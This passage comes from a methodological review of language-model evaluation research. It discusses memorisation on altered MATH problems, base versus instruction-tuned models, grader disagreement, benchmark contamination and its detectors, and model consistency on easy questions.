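| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 58.8 | 51.6 | 27.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

All 18 models did worse on the hard versions. But these versions also need more advanced mathematics, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, so even a model that had memorised nothing would lose accuracy. They offer several ways to separate the effect of memorisation from the effect of harder mathematics.

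The simple versions need the same method as the originals, so a large drop in score on them suggests that the model memorised particular problems. Most models' scores dropped little, with MetaMath-13B the clearest exception. It scored 32.3% on original problems from MATH's training split, which developers may train on, but 5.2% on those from the test split. On the simple versions, it scored 7.3% and 7.8% respectively, so it no longer did better on the training problems once the details changed. The strongest models did not show this pattern.

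The researchers also read 20 errors each from o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all on hard versions of problems that the model had solved in an easier version. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to an assumption or technique carried over from the original problem. With only 20 errors, the true share for o1-mini could be from about 22% to 61%. Most of the errors they read were of other kinds, such as algebra slips or missed cases.

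Finally, they put the original problem and its solution in the prompt before the altered problem. For the larger closed models, this fixed 24% to 40% of the earlier errors on the hard versions, but it also made the models fail some problems they had solved without the example. For most models the net gain was under 5%. The altered problem is the same with and without the example, so its difficulty can't explain the new errors, though random variation between runs may explain some. This is good evidence that a similar-looking solution in the prompt can mislead a model, but weaker evidence that a solution seen in training can.

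A cleaner control would be problems that are as hard as the altered ones but have no well-known original. The study also includes no base models, so it can't show whether instruction tuning makes a model more likely to reuse an old method.

### Comparing base and tuned models

Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, did test both. They took eight base models, from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters, and the tuned version of each. A model got credit for a question if any of its 20 attempts was correct. These are some of the results on GSM8K, the set of school word problems, in percent:

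| Model | Base, no examples | Tuned, no examples | Base, 8 examples | Tuned, 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.5 | 84.8 | 83.3 | 85.8 |
| Llama3-3B | 56.7 | 61.9 | 73.9 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.7 | 67.0 | 96.2 | 97.4 |
| Llama3-70B | 90.8 | 58.2 | 95.4 | 91.5 |
| Kimi-K2 | 98.9 | 67.6 | 97.9 | 95.8 |

Without worked examples in the prompt, the base version did better than the tuned version in seven of the eight pairs, often by around 30 points. With eight examples, each version did better in four pairs, and the gaps were small.

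On MedCalc, a test of clinical calculations such as risk scores and drug doses, the base version scored higher than the tuned version in six of the eight pairs when the prompt had no examples. Kimi-K2's base version scored 76.2%, compared with 70.1% for its tuned version.

Munjal and colleagues also gave four of the tuned models the hard versions of the MATH problems. Kimi-K2 scored 94.20% on MATH-500 and 76.34% on the hard versions. They take these results as signs that tuned models depend on the form of the prompt and that the gains from tuning are brittle.

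### Other explanations for the gaps

The fall from 94.20% to 76.34% is weak evidence about the effect of tuning, because the paper gives no base-model scores on the hard versions. The base version of Kimi-K2 might have fallen just as far. MATH-500 is also too easy a baseline, since it includes problems of every level and the hard versions come only from level 5, so the right comparison would be the score on the 279 original problems.

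The GSM8K gaps do compare base and tuned models, but the researchers generated the 20 attempts differently for each group. For the base models, they started each attempt with a different one of the 20 most likely first tokens, then always picked the most likely next token, which forces the attempts to differ. For the tuned models, they drew 20 samples at a temperature of 0.05, which makes the attempts nearly identical.

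When any success counts, varied attempts are a large advantage. Suppose a model solves a certain problem on 15% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 is

$$1 - (1 - 0.15)^{20} \approx 0.96$$

If all 20 attempts give the same result, the chance is still 0.15. A base model could therefore beat its tuned version on this measure while being much less accurate on a single attempt.

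The MedCalc results fit this explanation. The base versions did better in all eight pairs on risk scores and diagnosis, where many answers are small whole numbers that one of 20 varied attempts could match by luck. On laboratory values, which are harder to guess, the tuned version did better in three pairs, including Kimi-K2's.

The answer format also differed. The tuned models had to put their reasoning and answer into JSON, while the base models could write freely and a small language model extracted their answers. Without examples, tuned Qwen3-0.6B scored 84.8% on GSM8K, and tuned Kimi-K2, with over a thousand times as many parameters, scored 67.6%. Kimi-K2 is unlikely to be worse at school arithmetic, especially as it scored 95.8% with examples. More likely, the larger models often gave answers in a form that the scoring missed, and the examples fixed that. The models would still depend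 on the prompt, but for the format of their answers, as in the JSON failures after rewording.

Some of the MedCalc figures also look like copying errors. The base versions of SmolLM-3B and Llama3-3B come from different developers and differ by 30 points on GSM8K. But on MedCalc they have the same score in six of the seven categories, and their overall scores are 61.89% and 62.08%. The two largest gaps between base and tuned models, 22.6 and 33.1 points, depend on these base scores. The base Qwen3-0.6B with one worked example also has the same score in every category as Qwen3-8B without examples.

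### When graders disagree

Mathematical answers cause a further problem, because a program has to decide whether two expressions are equal. Munjal and colleagues scored the same MATH-500 responses with a standard grader and with another program, Math-Verify:

| Model | Grader | Base (%) | Tuned (%) | Base lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Standard | 88.8 | 78.0 | 10.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | Math-Verify | 85.2 | 84.4 | 0.8 |
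| Kimi-K2 | Standard | 93.8 | 94.2 | −0.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | Math-Verify | 89.0 | 88.6 | 0.4 |
| Llama3-3B | Standard | 29.0 | 67.2 | −38.2 |
| Llama3-3B | Math-Verify | 33.6 | 64.2 | −30.6 |

Changing the grader nearly eliminates the base model's lead for Qwen3-14B and reverses the tiny gap for Kimi-K2. Tuning Llama3-3B produces a large gain under both graders.

Neither program is reliable. In the examples the researchers checked by hand, Math-Verify rejected a correct answer of one quarter because the model used a different LaTeX command for the fraction. Both programs rejected the answer "C" because the reference had it in brackets.

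The choice of grader also affects how much altering a problem appears to lower a model's score. Tuned Qwen3-14B's score drops by 38.2 points from MATH-500 to the hard versions under the standard grader, but by only 16.3 under Math-Verify. The same change of grader increases Kimi-K2's drop from 17.9 to 23.7 points.

Munjal and colleagues state in their limitations that they make no causal claim about instruction tuning, and they leave the use of identical sampling for both groups to future work. That comparison would use the same sampling, prompts and grader throughout and report single-attempt accuracy A on the 279 originals and their hard versions. The quantity of interest is how much further the tuned model falls:

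$$\left(A_{\text{tuned}}^{\text{orig}} - A_{\text{tuned}}^{\text{hard}}\right) - \left(A_{\text{base}}^{\text{orig}} - A_{\text{base}}^{\text{hard}}\right)$$

Even this could mislead if the base model scored very low on the originals, because it would have little accuracy to lose.

### Contamination as a rival explanation

Benchmark contamination could also make a tuned model's score fall on altered problems, even if its instruction data had no flaws. A model pretrained on the MATH problems could recall their solutions on the standard test but would have to solve the altered problems.

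Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, found extreme contamination in recent base models. They gave four models a few solved examples and a test question, and let each model keep writing after its answer. They then searched the extra text for other questions from the same test. A match counted only if the model had written out the complete question, any options and the reference answer, none of which was in the prompt. These are results for five of the 20 benchmarks, as the percentage of each test set that the model reproduced:

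| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | MiMo-V2.5-Base | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1 | 73.8 | 96.3 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 85.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.8 | 4.4 | 80.1 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.6 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

ERNIE reproduced a spelling mistake, "examble", from one HumanEval problem. Such matches are very hard to explain unless the model was exposed to the test. Finding no matches is weaker evidence that it wasn't, since a model can have trained on a question without writing it out under these conditions.

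When Qin and colleagues marked every reproduced question wrong, ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last of the four models. This adjustment penalizes ERNIE for reproduced questions it could have solved anyway, but misses questions it memorized and did not reproduce.

Contamination can also enter after pretraining. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a coding agent, had to harmonise a melody in a task whose hidden tests check the range of each voice. The instructions gave no ranges, but when the model was prompted to list its instructions, its output included all four ranges, correctly. In normal runs, its output included apparent hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor.

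Qin and colleagues also ran an altered-problem test for coding agents, using 89 tasks with changed requirements or starting code. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the changed ones, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. As in the mathematics tests, these drops are ambiguous because the changed tasks may also be harder.

Munjal and colleagues tested none of these models, so the results for these models show only that contamination is a serious possibility in their study. It could explain part of the fall on altered problems. It explains less naturally why base models beat tuned ones on GSM8K, since a tuned model starts from the base model's weights and should have seen the same questions.

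### How much exposure changes a score

Finding a test question in the training data does not show how much it helped the model. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured this directly with 2,048 new programming and database tasks, each with four options and no clue to which was correct. For each model and type of task, Singh trained two sets of added weights, one on the answers to half of the tasks and the other on the answers to the rest, so that the same task could be tested with and without exposure to its answer.

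Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, from a base of about 25%. The size of this gain depends on the design, which repeated each training record 32 times, so it doesn't predict the effect in a released model. The more general result is that the benefit remained when the tasks were changed. It was 3.2 to 10.3 points after paraphrasing and 2.8 to 5.6 points after changes to the names and structure of the data.

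A model can therefore pass a paraphrase test because of contamination. Singh's altered tasks kept the same correct option, so the memorised answer still helped. The altered MATH problems always have a different answer, so a model that repeats the old one gets them wrong. Developers who want to detect recall need to alter problems in a way that changes the answer.

### Detecting contamination

A common test gives a model the first part of a benchmark question and flags the question if the model's continuation closely matches the missing words. In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand (2026) tried this on seven open models, using MATH-500 and 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME competitions. The 30 problems from 2026 are newer than all seven models, while the 30 from 2025 are newer than only four.

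The result depends heavily on how many words are hidden. With 60% of each problem shown, the test flagged Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31.5% of the MATH-500 problems with at most eight words hidden, but on 5.5% of those with at least 25 hidden. Short endings are easy to guess, and many AIME problems end with a request such as "Find m+n". With 80% of the text shown, the models completed 8.6% of the AIME problems exactly (6.2% of those from 2026). With 60% or less shown, they completed none exactly.

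Because a model can guess how some questions end, Anand discounted a match if models from other families also came close to completing the question. Matches then remained on 11.4% of MATH-500 questions for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and on 0.6% to 1.4% for two models from Qwen3, the family that Munjal and colleagues tested.

However, low figures for tuned models are only weak evidence against contamination. Earlier work found that the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 exactly, but a reasoning model that DeepSeek tuned from it was flagged on only 1.6% after Anand's correction. Tuning may have removed the ability to recite questions while leaving some of the benefit of having seen them, so it is worth testing the base model as well.

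*Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2025) compared contamination detectors on models deliberately trained on 300 questions, with 300 similar questions held back. The table gives the range of F1 scores, in percent, over four models and two benchmarks.

| Detector | What counts as a sign of contamination | F1 |
|---|---|---|
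| Truncated question | The model answers correctly from the last seven words | 50.5–71.0 |
| Option order | The original order is the most probable one | 77.7–96.2 |
| Option completion | The model writes out an option it has not been shown | 81.9–100 |

Flagging all 600 questions would score 66.7, and the truncated-question test scored lower in half the cases. It is a partial-input test, which a model can pass by guessing or using general knowledge. Option completion did best overall, and it also works on closed models because it doesn't need access to the model's probabilities. All three detectors had an easy task, though, because the models had trained on the leaked questions ten times.

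### Consistency in current models

The models in Munjal and colleagues' study are no longer the strongest. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three variants. A variant changes names, order or visual details but requires the same skill, and its answer may differ.

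The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% on a stricter measure, the chance of getting all four questions in a family right four times each. Each model answered every question six times. If it was right c_j times on question j, the family's score is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \binom{c_j}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

One wrong answer among the 24 attempts lowers the score to 5/15, or a third. Much of the gap between 97% and 86% therefore comes from requiring 16 correct answers in a row. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, had a 93.8% chance of answering a question correctly four times in a row. If failures on the four questions in a family were independent, its family score would be 0.938⁴, or 77.4%, but its actual score was 80.5%.

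The results are good evidence that strong models still fail unpredictably on easy questions, but they do not show that the tuning data causes these failures, because Kelly and colleagues did not test base models or examine training data. They also kept only questions that at least one model in a panel had failed, so the failure rates are higher than they would be on ordinary easy questions.

The errors also differ from those we would expect if the models had memorised the original questions. The originals were new, and the 12 best models did about as well on them as on the variants. About half of the average shortfall on the strict measure came from questions that a model answered correctly on some tries and wrongly on others, even with an identical prompt. A judge model classed 73% of wrong answers as errors of visual perception, such as miscounting overlapping objects.

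Another 8% of the wrong answers do look like pattern-matching. In these, the model accepted a false premise or gave the textbook answer to a well-known riddle in which a key condition had changed. These answers make up less than 1% of all responses. Well-known riddles are also common on the web, so the model could have learned the standard answers in pretraining.
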